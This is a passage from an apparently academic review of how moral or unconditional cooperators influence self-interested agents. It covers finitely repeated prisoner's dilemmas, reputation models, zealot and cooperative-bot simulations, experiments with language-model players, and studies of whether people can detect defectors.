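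The agents that evolved in this way were generous to members of their own group and answered generosity with more generosity, but they gave outsiders little and reduced their giving over time. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern among Ngenika and Perepka people in Papua New Guinea, who played a game in which the experimenters doubled whatever one player gave another. This supports the combined model, although people might also have learned such habits from living among trusted neighbours and distrusted rivals.

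Competition can also make people cooperate without selection. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports an experiment in which contributions to a common pot rose sharply when groups competed, even though the researchers formed new groups every round. Competition brought each player's interests closer to the group's, which gave even self-interested players a reason to contribute.

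## When calculating agents cooperate because moral agents are present

Moral agents, like competition between groups, can give maximisers a reason to cooperate in some games. They can do so in the trust game, when a maximiser will meet them again, or when the group needs a minimum number of contributions, but not in a single simultaneous prisoner's dilemma.

### A game with a known last round

Repetition alone does not make self-interested players cooperate if everyone knows when the game will end. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) sets out the standard argument, called backward induction. Cooperating in the last round cannot bring any later reward, so two self-interested players will both defect in it. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, they gain nothing by cooperating in the round before, and so on back to the first. Over ten rounds they earn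 10 each, when they could have earned 30 each by cooperating throughout.

Now suppose there is a probability p that the maximiser's partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Otherwise the partner always defects. The tit-for-tat player is a conditional moral cooperator who returns cooperation, even in the last round, because his rule requires it.

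The maximiser could defect throughout. Or she could cooperate until the last round and then defect, giving up earlier if her partner defects. Against tit-for-tat, the second plan earns her 3 in each of the first n − 1 rounds and 5 in the last. Always defecting would earn her 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, so she gains 2(n − 1) by cooperating. Against a partner who always defects, she loses 1, because she cooperates once before she finds out. Cooperating until the last round is therefore better than always defecting if

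2(n − 1)p > 1 − p, or p > 1/(2n − 1).

The required probability is one third for two rounds, about 5 per cent for ten and 1 per cent for fifty. For other payoffs, this probability, p, must exceed (P − S) / [(n − 1)(R − P) + (P − S)]. The temptation payoff T does not appear because a maximiser who meets a reciprocator collects it exactly once under either plan, in the first round or in the last.

The following table gives her total earnings over ten rounds. It also includes a third plan and two other kinds of partner, an unconditional cooperator and a grim trigger player, who cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for good.

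| Maximiser's plan | Partner always defects | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 14 | 14 | 50 |
| Cooperate until the last round, unless the partner defects | 9 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Defect once, then cooperate until the last round if the partner cooperated | 10 | 31 | 14 at most | 34 |

The third plan works because tit-for-tat forgives. The partner's first move reveals his type, so the maximiser can defect in the first round and make amends if he turns out to be a reciprocator. This lowers her payoff by 1 if he is a reciprocator and raises it by 1 if he is not. In games of three or more rounds, it is her best plan whenever p is below one half. She still cooperates with a reciprocator for most of the game, but only after testing him. A grim-trigger partner never forgives, so against him the threshold of 1/(2n − 1) is exact and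 she cooperates from the start.

An unconditional cooperator gives a calculating agent no reason to cooperate in any round, because defecting never leaves her worse off later. Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, describe early two-player experiments in which people behaved much like calculating agents. In one of these, from 1965, unconditional cooperation brought some cooperation in return at first, but participants who realised that their partner would never retaliate tended to switch to steady defection.

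### Maximisers who imitate reciprocators

So far, we have assumed that a partner who isn't a reciprocator always defects. But he might be a maximiser too, and might realise that the other player is unsure about him. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) analyses this case. Suppose Carla is a maximiser. She believes there is a small probability p that Ray can only play tit-for-tat, and that otherwise he is a maximiser too.

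If Ray ever departs from tit-for-tat, Carla knows that he is a maximiser. Backward induction then applies and they each earn 1 in every remaining round, so Ray has a reputation to lose.

Carla can cooperate until Ray defects and then defect for good. If he is a reciprocator, she earns 3 a round. If he isn't, she loses at most 1 compared with mutual defection, in the round when he first defects. Over n rounds she can therefore expect to earn at least 2pn − 1 more than under mutual defection, which is a large amount in a long enough game, however small p is.

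Ray can share in that gain by imitating tit-for-tat. A player who copies his partner's last move never finishes more than 5 points behind her, because she can exploit him only once before he retaliates. When many rounds remain, his share of the future gains exceeds what he could get by defecting now.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on p and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so almost all rounds of a sufficiently long game are cooperative. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula implies that nobody defects while more than 6/p + 3 rounds remain, as long as the players do not settle on an equilibrium that is worse for them than another. If p is 10 per cent, defection is therefore possible only in the last 63 rounds. The true number is probably much lower. Even if Carla were certain that Ray was a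 reciprocator, the formula would allow defection in the last nine rounds, although she would have reason to defect only in the last. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the ten-round games that most experimenters use, but its reasoning may still apply to them.

Moral agents can thus affect pairs they do not belong to. Carla and Ray may both be maximisers, and they cooperate because, for all Carla knows, Ray might not be one. Kreps and colleagues also describe a case in which Carla knows that Ray is a maximiser, but he isn't sure that she knows. He keeps pretending not to be one in the hope of deceiving her, and she acts as if he has succeeded because this benefits her too.

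However, this doubt would presumably not last if there were no reciprocators, because people who had played many partners would notice. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* adds maximisers to an evolutionary model that also contains tit-for-tat players, so that the model explains the uncertainty that Kreps and colleagues assumed.

### A rule and a taste

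Kreps and colleagues also considered a player who follows no rule of reciprocity but enjoys mutual cooperation more than exploiting his partner. Ao and Wu's conditional cooperators have this kind of conscience, which influences maximisers much less than a rule of reciprocity does.

Suppose Ray might have this taste, but both players know that Carla is a maximiser. Carla will defect in the last round, and so will Ray, because even if he has the taste, he enjoys cooperation only when it is mutual. Backward induction then works as before, and they defect in every round. If each thinks the other might have the taste, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each also expects the other to do so. Mutual defection from the start remains possible. A tit-for-tat player returns cooperation even from someone he knows to be selfish, and in a long game the mere possibility of such a partner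 rules out constant defection.

### Experiments on reputation

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory by varying how likely people were to face a reciprocator. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the design. Some people played 20 games of ten rounds, each with a new partner, while others played 200 single rounds with changing partners. Two further versions of the ten-round game included a chance that the partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat, 50 per cent in one version and 0.1 per cent in the other.

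People cooperated most when the probability of meeting the computer was 50 per cent, and least in the single rounds. By the end of the session, over 60 per cent of those in the ten-round games cooperated in the first round of a game, but fewer than 10 per cent did in the last. Calculating players would behave in roughly this way. Concern for the partner can hardly explain why people cooperated more when the partner was more likely to be a computer.

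Calculation does not explain all of the cooperation, because some people continued to cooperate in single rounds, where they could not build a reputation. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people were altruistic, and that this made the reputations others tried to build plausible. Cooperation was about equally common whether the probability of meeting the computer was 0.1 per cent or zero, which makes sense if people already expected to meet some human reciprocators.

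Later experiments cast doubt on the details of the theory. Embrey and colleagues report that in 2015 Cox and others showed first movers how their partners had behaved in an earlier repeated game. If cooperation depended on uncertainty about the partner's type, this information should have made people cooperate less, but they cooperated more. In another experiment, Kagel and McGee read the discussions of two-person teams playing the game. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round earlier, but didn't consider that their opponents might be doing the same. Their calculations were much simpler than Carla and Ray's.

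### A month of ten-round games

If players keep trying to defect one round before their partners, cooperation may disappear as they gain experience. In a 1986 experiment by Selten and Stoecker, the average round in which players intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. A laboratory session is too short to show where this process ends.

*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an online experiment that ran over 20 consecutive weekdays. Participants played 20 ten-round games a day with randomly chosen, anonymous partners, for payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, after playing an average of 375 games each.

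For about a week, players defected earlier and earlier in the game, and then this trend stopped. By then, 58 of the 94 players typically cooperated until a particular round, usually one of the last few, and defected from then on. The other 36, whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators, almost never defected first. They stopped cooperating within a game if their partner defected, but started again with the next partner. They earned less than the other players every day from the second day on. For example, when a resilient cooperator met someone who defected only in the last round, she earned 46 points and her partner 52. Players still cooperated in more than 84 per cent of rounds.

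The payoffs show why a minority of this size can stop the decline. Suppose that 40 per cent of players are resilient and all the others start defecting in round 5. A maximiser who starts defecting in round 4 earns 40 points. One who waits until round 10, the last round, earns 36 against the early defectors and 52 against resilient cooperators, for an average of 42.4. Defecting before everyone else is therefore no longer the best plan. But if all the other maximisers waited until round 10, a maximiser would gain by starting in round 9, so the maximisers do not all wait until the end.

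To test the effect of having fewer resilient cooperators, Mao and colleagues simulated players who learned from experience which round was best for defecting. With no resilient cooperators, the players eventually defected from the first round. With 40 per cent, cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games. The critical share was about 10 per cent. The formula for the simplified case gives exactly this figure for ten rounds with these payoffs, since resilient cooperators effectively play grim trigger within each game. Below that share, a maximiser has no reason to start cooperating if the other maximisers always defect.

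The 58 behaved much as calculating agents would, and some said in an exit survey that they had begun defecting earlier after others exploited them. However, Mao and colleagues did not vary the number of resilient cooperators among the human players, so the claim that resilient cooperators stabilised cooperation depends on the simulation. Players may also have worked out that they would meet the same people again, even though they could not recognise them.

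Not all the resilient cooperators were clearly moral, either. Some mentioned fairness, guilt or the other person's earnings. Others thought cooperating would benefit them in such a long experiment, and some gave no reason beyond their habit of cooperating unless their partner defected. Their motives make no difference to maximisers, as long as their behaviour is reliable.

### Partners known to retaliate

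In all these experiments, people had to guess how their partners would behave. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed the guesswork in *Facing the Grim Truth* by having people play against a computer and telling them it would follow grim trigger. The computer could not benefit from their cooperation, so concern for the partner gave them no reason to cooperate.

Participants in these games didn't know which round would be the last, but they knew the probability that another would follow. Cooperation earned them 75 points a round, while defecting earned 120 points once and 30 in every later round. Always cooperating was therefore the best plan if the probability of another round was above one half, and always defecting was best if it was below.

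Two maximisers can also sustain cooperation in such a game, but they could just as well get stuck defecting. A partner who is sure to reciprocate removes that risk if the maximiser knows this and another round is likely enough, because cooperating is then her only best reply.

One hundred students and 149 online workers each played 24 such games. When the probability of another round rose from 10 to 70 per cent, first-round cooperation rose from 10 to 76 per cent among students and from 26 to 74 per cent among workers. People therefore responded strongly to the value of future cooperation, even though nobody else stood to gain from their choices. This is good evidence that calculation can produce cooperation with a reciprocator.

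But they calculated badly. Only two students and one worker made the best choice in all 48 of their decisions. More than half of each group cooperated at least once after they had already defected in the same game, which could only lose them points because the computer never cooperated again after a defection. Many people also began by cooperating and then defected in a round they seem to have guessed would be the last. Duffy and colleagues found that this became more common with experience, although the probability of another round never changed within a game.

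When the probability of another round was 40 per cent, more than half of the participants mistakenly cooperated in the first round, at a cost to themselves and with no benefit to anyone. Some of the cooperation that Andreoni and Miller attributed to altruism may also have had causes such as habit or a poor understanding of the game.

### Contributions that must reach a threshold

Unconditional cooperators can change a maximiser's best reply even in a game played only once, if the benefit depends on a minimum number of contributions. Suppose five neighbours can each pay 1 towards repairing a shared road, and each gains 4 if at least three pay. Nobody gets their money back if too few pay. Moral neighbours always pay, while maximisers pay only if doing so raises their expected gain by more than 1.

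| Moral contributors | Maximisers who pay in equilibrium | Does the road get repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or three | Only if three pay |
| 1 | None, or two | Only if two pay |
| 2 | One | Yes |
| 3 or more | None | Yes |

With at most one moral contributor, a maximiser who was the only maximiser to pay would lose 1, because the total would still be below three. It is therefore an equilibrium for no maximiser to pay. With two moral contributors, this is no longer an equilibrium, because one more payment completes the repair. A maximiser who expects no other maximiser to pay then earns 3 by paying and nothing by refusing.

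Each of the three maximisers would still prefer one of the others to pay. If they can't agree on who should, there is also an equilibrium in which each pays with probability one half. A maximiser who pays earns 3 for certain, and one who refuses also earns 3 on average, because there is a three in four chance that at least one of the other two will pay. The road gets repaired seven times out of eight.

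A third moral contributor makes the repair certain but removes the maximisers' reason to contribute. The moral contributors then earn 3 each and the maximisers 4. Moral contributors can therefore discourage maximisers from contributing as well as encourage them. If three maximisers would have contributed without any moral contributors, each of the first three moral contributors to join contributes in place of one of them, and the total stays at three. Moral contributors raise the total only if the maximisers would have failed to reach the threshold by themselves.

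### Consistent contributors

Many shared benefits have no threshold and grow with each contribution. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that unconditional cooperators could still start a chain reaction in such cases. Conditional cooperators would follow their example, and once enough people were cooperating, others would join because they were ashamed of free riding. Weber and Murnighan looked for this effect in groups of four.

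In three of their four studies, each member started every round with 60 units, or the equivalent in money, and could keep them or put them in a group account. Each contribution paid 40 units to every member, so a contributor earned 20 less in that round than if she had kept her units, whatever the others did. A maximiser would never contribute for the sake of that round's payoff.

Weber and Murnighan first reanalysed other researchers' experiments. In one, 12 people, spread across nine of the 35 groups, contributed in all six rounds. The other members of those groups contributed 1.96 times on average in the last four rounds, compared with 1.34 in groups without a consistent contributor. In another experiment, which offered either a high or a low return on contributions, people gave larger amounts alongside a consistent contributor only when the return was high. These comparisons do not establish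 that consistent contributors caused others to contribute more, because people are also more likely to keep contributing if the rest of their group does.

In the third study, a research assistant secretly joined some of the groups and contributed in all 20 rounds. The other members contributed 9.50 times on average in the last 16 rounds, compared with 6.95 in the control groups. In the last five rounds, they contributed 65 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent in the control groups. In the fourth study, members of groups with an assistant contributed about 11 times in the last 16 rounds, compared with 4 times in groups without any consistent contributor.

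These differences are probably too large. Weber and Murnighan excluded a control group from the third study because one of its members had contributed in each of the first 18 rounds. Including it raises the control average from 6.95 to about 8.3. In the fourth study, five of the nine control groups had consistent contributors of their own, and including those groups raises the control average from 4 to about 8.9. Dropping the most cooperative control groups exaggerates the assistant's effect, but keeping them may understate it, since their own consistent contributors may have influenced others. The true effect of having a consistent contributor in the group, compared with having none, probably lies in between.

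Some early contributions could have been strategic, because a maximiser might contribute to keep conditional cooperators contributing. That reason disappears as a known last round approaches, but in the third study the assistant's presence made a large difference in those late rounds. Weber and Murnighan think that a consistent contributor makes cooperation seem like the group's norm. In the fourth study, members of groups with an assistant agreed more strongly that, for example, contributing was morally right. They answered after playing, however, so their own choices may have influenced their answers.

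The fourth study also provides more direct evidence against calculation. In some groups, the assistant posed as a part-time secretary. The other members rated the secretary as very unresponsive to what others did, with an average score of 1.4, against 4.7 for a randomly chosen member of the control groups. They seem to have recognised that the secretary would contribute regardless. A maximiser who recognised this would have had no reason to contribute because of the secretary, but the other members still contributed in about 10 of the last 16 rounds.

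## When agents copy one another: fixed cooperators in a population

The people who kept contributing alongside Weber and Murnighan's secretary may simply have followed her example. Many models of catalysis, a rise in other agents' cooperation caused by the presence of moral cooperators, similarly assume that agents imitate one another. From time to time, each agent compares itself with another and tends to copy whichever earns more, rather than working out its best reply.

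### Close and loose copying

Most of these models use the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics. An agent earning π_A picks another agent at random, who earns π_B, and copies that agent's move with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_B − π_A))).

β is the intensity of selection. If β is zero, agents ignore payoffs and copy with probability one half. If β is large, they nearly always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less.

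Suppose that some agents always cooperate and never copy anyone. Researchers call them zealots, or Samaritans if they are machines. Let m be their share of the whole population, and let the population be well mixed, so that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In the donation game, defectors then earn about c more than cooperators, whatever the value of m.

Fixed cooperators still make a difference, because others can copy them but they never copy defectors. When c = 1 and β = 0.1, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches 52.5 per cent of the time, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches 47.5 per cent of the time. Without fixed cooperators, that small gap is enough for defection to take over a large population. But if 10 per cent of agents are fixed cooperators and all but a few of the rest also cooperate, only 90 per cent of the agents who might look at a defector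 can copy him. Defectors then gain recruits at a rate of 0.9 × 52.5, or 47.25 per cent, and switch to cooperation at a rate of 47.5 per cent. Defection slowly dies out, even though defectors earn more throughout.

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, modelled this process for large populations. Their equation implies that the share of imitators who cooperate in the long run is

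m / [(1 − m)(e^(βc) − 1)],

and that all of them cooperate once m reaches 1 − e^(−βc). With c = 1, this gives:

| Intensity of selection (β) | Imitators cooperating if m is 10% | Imitators cooperating if m is 30% | Fixed cooperators needed for everyone to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 66% | 39% |
| 1 | 6% | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.3% |

A small minority can therefore bring everyone else along only if people pay very little attention to payoffs.

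### Zealots and critical mass

Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a different copying rule and a milder dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 1, defecting on a cooperator pays T, and anyone who faces a defector gets 0. Ordinary players copy someone from the whole population, and a player's chance of being the model rises with his payoff, to a degree that depends on a number w between 0 and 1. If there are y zealots for every ordinary player, everyone ends up cooperating when

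T ≤ 1 + y/w.

With five zealots per 100 ordinary players and w = 0.1, this holds for any temptation up to 1.5. With w = 1, it holds only up to 1.05, and at a temptation of 1.5 just 10 per cent of ordinary players cooperate. The outcome does not depend on how many players cooperate at the start. Cooperation was almost as high when the zealots followed their principle only 90 per cent of the time and otherwise copied others as ordinary players do.

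Masuda's game favors cooperators more than the donation game does because cooperating with a defector doesn't lower a player's payoff. When cooperation is rare, cooperators earn almost as much as defectors, so cooperation can become established more easily.

Masuda argued that people do copy loosely, and cited an experiment in which subjects failed to imitate the best earner about 30 per cent of the time. That may not be loose enough for cooperation to spread from a small group. Suppose that in the donation game a cooperator who looks at a defector switches 70 per cent of the time, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches 30 per cent of the time. By the formula above, fixed cooperators would have to make up 57 per cent of the population to get everyone else to cooperate. At 10 per cent, only about 8 per cent of the others would cooperate. This calculation is rough, since the size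 of the payoff gap also affects how often people switch, but it suggests that a few fixed cooperators would have little effect in a real dilemma of this kind.

Fixed cooperators, or zealots, can achieve much more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because in a stag hunt cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, simulated 10,000 agents using the Fermi rule with β = 10. In the stag hunt, almost no ordinary agents cooperated until zealots reached a critical mass of about 15 per cent of the population, and beyond that point all of them did. In the prisoner's dilemma, zealots had little effect at any share up to one half.

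In a third game, hawk-dove, an agent does best by cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator. Zealots made other agents in this game less cooperative, because they gave defectors more cooperators to exploit. Moral contributors to the shared road sometimes had a similar effect.

The critical mass depends on β, which sets how strongly agents prefer to copy more successful agents. In a stag hunt with other payoffs and an unlimited population, Cardillo and Masuda found that the critical mass was about 40 zealots per 100 ordinary agents when β was 10, but only eight when β was 1. It may also depend on the copying rule. Under replicator dynamics, they report a critical mass of about 0.3 in all three games, although they describe the results under the two rules as qualitatively the same.

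Networks can change the result for the prisoner's dilemma. When each agent had six neighbours, zealots still produced no critical mass effect. In a scale-free network, where a few agents have very many connections, cooperation rose clearly once zealots exceeded a quarter of the population. But this result did not hold in the same way when agents compared their average payoff per neighbour instead of their total payoff, so it partly depends on how much highly connected agents can earn.

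### Samaritan and Discriminatory machines

Booker and colleagues compared two kinds of machine in a population of people who copy one another. Samaritan machines cooperate with everyone. Discriminatory machines predict whether a person will cooperate or defect, then do the same. In the main model, their predictions are always correct.

Defectors who look at Samaritans may copy them, but Samaritans don't change the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors. Discriminatory machines do change it, because each one makes the same move as the person it is dealing with. For the same reason, they set no example in this model. If they make up a share m of the population, a cooperator earns mb − c more than a defector, so cooperation spreads when m exceeds c/b. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold for assortment, since in both cases cooperators receive more of the help than defectors do.

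With b = 3 and c = 1, the shares of machines needed for everyone to cooperate are:

| Intensity of selection (β) | Samaritan machines | Discriminatory machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 33% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 33% |

Samaritans are therefore more effective than Discriminatory machines when people copy success loosely, and less effective when people copy it closely. Booker and colleagues found the same reversal in populations of 100 people. Samaritans also have an advantage when all the people defect at first, because they give people a cooperator to copy, whereas Discriminatory machines defect until somebody tries cooperating.

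The published version of the study, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), adds that people who can tell machines from humans cooperate more if they ignore the machines' payoffs. In the 2023 equation, with β = 1 and 10 per cent Samaritans, about 6 per cent of people cooperate if they judge machines as they judge humans. This rises to 12 per cent if they ignore the machines' payoffs and copy them half the time.

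Booker and colleagues also placed Samaritans at random on a square grid and a scale-free network, with b = 2 and c = 1. Samaritans produced high cooperation at β = 0.1 but barely prevented complete defection at β = 5, the highest intensity tested. The scale-free result is less favourable than Cardillo and Masuda's, probably in part because the temptation to defect was larger. Neither study tested placing the fixed cooperators in the best-connected positions.

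Unconditional helpers can even damage cooperation that already exists. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024) placed agents on a large grid, each with eight neighbours, and made up to half of them bots that always cooperate. Without bots, cooperators on a grid can survive a mild dilemma by forming clusters and helping one another. When agents copied success closely, bots broke up these clusters, because defectors next to a bot earned a lot at its expense and their neighbours copied them. When agents copied success loosely, bots raised cooperation both on the grid and in a well-mixed population.

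Si and colleagues kept the Fermi rule but varied the kind of strategy that agents could copy. Bots harmed cooperation when agents either cooperated or defected, and also when each agent chose a degree of cooperation. In a third version, each agent had a probability of cooperating but had to either cooperate or defect in each round, and here bots raised cooperation even when copying was close. This was partly because the bots cooperated 90 per cent of the time and earned a high payoff when they occasionally defected. A neighbour who saw that payoff might then copy the bot's strategy of usually cooperating.

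Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* that helping selectively also worked better in the ultimatum game. In their model, 100 human proposers offer either half of a sum or a tenth of it, and 100 human receivers either accept anything or insist on half. Machines that always offered half became useless when people copied success closely, because receivers got the generous offer whether or not they insisted on it, so insisting brought no advantage. Machines that rejected low offers did better because they made such offers less profitable, but it took about 58 of them to bring about fairness when copying was closest. Fewer machines were enough under close copying if they offered half only to receivers who would insist on it.

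### Cooperative bots among people

Experiments with people have been less encouraging than the models with loose copying. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied 236 people in groups of three humans and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each token returned 0.375 of a token to the person who gave it. Depending on the group, the bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the previous round's average.

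The bot's behaviour had no significant effect on how much people gave. They gave 40 to 50 tokens at the start and 30 to 40 by the end, whichever bot they had. People in groups with a free-riding bot gave an estimated 1.1 tokens more than those in groups with an always-contributing one, with a margin of error of about 5.6 tokens. Whether the experimenters had described the bot as a human or as an AI also made no significant difference. In a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards, people were no more likely to cooperate if their bot had been generous.

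This null result has two limitations. Players saw only the group's total contribution, so unlike Weber and Murnighan's participants, they could not identify the consistent contributor. The analysis also controlled for what the others had given in the previous round. People gave more after others had given more, so a generous bot might have had some indirect influence that the analysis left out.

A visible cooperator does not always fare better. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. Some played against other students and the rest against agents running on GPT-4, a language model. Before each game, the two players exchanged messages. Each agent had instructions to be selfish, cooperative, or fair while giving slightly more weight to its own interests.

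Cooperative agents almost always cooperated and kept their promises, but people cooperated with them significantly less than with other humans. Fair agents sometimes broke their promises, yet people cooperated with them about as often as with humans. Participants who faced cooperative agents were divided over whether most others would return the cooperation or exploit it. Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents behave more like humans, who cooperate willingly but not unconditionally. However, their analysis of broken promises is only correlational, and the agents also differed in what they wrote.

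People react to machines differently depending on the setting. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States in games played only once. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans, while the Americans cooperated with them less. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the language model GPT-5.2, which opened cooperatively and rarely defected first. People cooperated 49 per cent of the time without communication and 84 per cent after a single chat before play. When they could chat, they tended to cooperate unconditionally with the AI but to reciprocate with a human. But the model was not a fixed cooperator, and because play was repeated, some participants may have cooperated out of self-interest.

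### Language models facing fixed partners

Language models do not react to fixed cooperators as a payoff maximiser would. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine models against partners who always cooperated or always defected. In scenarios with an explicit moral issue, such as honest reporting between business partners, the models chose the moral action between 7.9 and 76.3 per cent of the time. All nine chose the corresponding action less often when the same games had no moral content.

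The partner's behaviour made little difference to most models. Backmann and colleagues measured how often a model's move matched its partner's previous one. A model that always did the same thing would score 50 per cent on average against these two partners. In the moral scenarios, eight of the nine models scored between 53 and 63 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76. Describing the situation as a moral one therefore did more to make these models cooperate than a cooperative partner did.

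Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five newer models in a game with a threshold. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone may lose what they have kept. In one condition, a model played with five scripted partners who always gave 4. The partners' 200 units were enough to meet the threshold, so the model could only lose by contributing. Every model still contributed something, whereas a maximiser would have given nothing. This was probably habit and not a response to the partners' example, because four of the five models also contributed when they played with copies of themselves and there was no risk of loss.

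Huynh and colleagues used the models' payoffs to simulate a population in which agents copied one another by the Fermi rule. In a population of six, all playing at one table, the model that contributed least took over, because whoever gives less than others at the same table keeps more. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, a model that gave exactly its fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high. In this larger population, agents compared themselves with players from other tables, including tables that had missed the target.

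*CoopEval* (2026) applied replicator dynamics to language models in social dilemmas. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, more cooperative models such as GPT-4o died out, and average payoffs fell.

### What carries over to maximisers

In a large well-mixed population, cooperators earn more than defectors exactly when a maximiser would gain by cooperating, so imitators behave more like maximisers the more reliably they copy higher earners. In the stag hunt where eight zealots per 100 ordinary agents were enough at β = 1, a maximiser would cooperate only if at least half of the population did. If all the maximisers were defecting, it would take as many zealots as maximisers to win them over. Eight per 100 is enough only because imitators often copy somebody who earns less than they do, which a maximiser would have no reason to do.

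On a network, even close imitators can act against their own interests. Suppose everyone on a square grid plays the donation game with four neighbours, with b = 3 and c = 1. A defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 3. If that neighbour has three other neighbours who cooperate, she earns 9 − 4 = 5, so the defector copies her. His payoff then drops to 3 − 4 = −1, because he has copied her move but does not have as many cooperating neighbours. A maximiser would compare the payoffs from his own two options and keep defecting.

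Discriminatory machines would influence both maximisers and imitators. If a share m of partners will match whatever a maximiser does, she earns mb − c more by cooperating than by defecting, and the same amount determines whether cooperation spreads by copying. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* makes the general point that mechanisms that use payoffs to align individual and group incentives should work however agents learn. Samaritans, which cooperate unconditionally, do not change those incentives in a prisoner's dilemma, so their success among loose imitators is no reason to expect that they could bring maximisers to cooperate.

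## Whether a conscience can be recognised or faked

Imitators can copy a cooperator without knowing her motives, but in the arguments from commitment, a conscience wins trust only if other people can tell who has one. Frank assumed that cheats copy the signs of honesty imperfectly, and Gauthier that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. To test how well people judge one another, experimenters have let strangers talk, had them play a prisoner's dilemma, and asked them to predict each other's choices.

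### Predicting a stranger's choice

Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published the best-known of these experiments in 1993. Ninety-nine people talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. They could promise to cooperate, but nothing forced them to keep the promise. Each person then played one game with each of the other two, for payoffs of $3, $2, $1 or $0, and predicted what the other player would do.

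About 74 per cent of the choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right 81 per cent of the time and predictions of defection 57 per cent, for an overall accuracy of 76 per cent. Random guesses that predicted cooperation just as often would have been right about 65 per cent of the time.

In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay describe three attempts to repeat this result and combine them with the original and two other replications. They measure accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that people predict cooperation from someone who will cooperate, divided by the odds that they predict it from someone who will defect. A ratio of 1 means that people cannot tell cooperators from defectors.

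| Study | Participants | Minutes of talk | Group size | Odds ratio (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 25 | 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 30 | 3 | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 10 to 20 | 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |
| Brosig, 2002, reanalysed | 143 | 10 | 2 | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
| All six studies combined | | | | 2.19 (1.34–3.57) |

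An odds ratio of 2.19 is a small effect. If people expect cooperation from 80 per cent of those who will cooperate, they also expect it from about 65 per cent of those who will defect. Accuracy also varied between the studies by much more than chance would explain. In the first of the new studies, which had the largest groups, people predicted no better than chance. That would fit the suggestion by Frank and his co-authors that people predict better after closer contact, but the third study had the highest accuracy of the three despite shorter conversations than the first.

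In the third study, players also learned each other's choices afterwards, which gave them a selfish reason to cooperate because they might meet again on campus. Leaving this study out lowers the combined ratio to 1.99. The analysis excludes people who openly said they would defect, because their partners always believed them. It measures how well people detect defectors among those who claim to be cooperative or say nothing, which is the ability Frank's theory depends on.

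### Small talk

People in these experiments knew about the game while they were talking, so they could discuss it and judge whether a particular promise sounded sincere. In ordinary life, recognising a conscience would often mean judging someone's character before there is any deal to discuss. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, tested this with 105 students, who talked in groups of three same-sex strangers for ten minutes about whatever they liked.

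The students learned only then that they would play a prisoner's dilemma. Each could keep 3 dollars or give them to another member of the group, who would receive double. After choosing, they guessed what the others had done, and each correct guess earned them a dollar. They got 109 of 206 guesses right, and chance alone would have produced 108.1 correct guesses.

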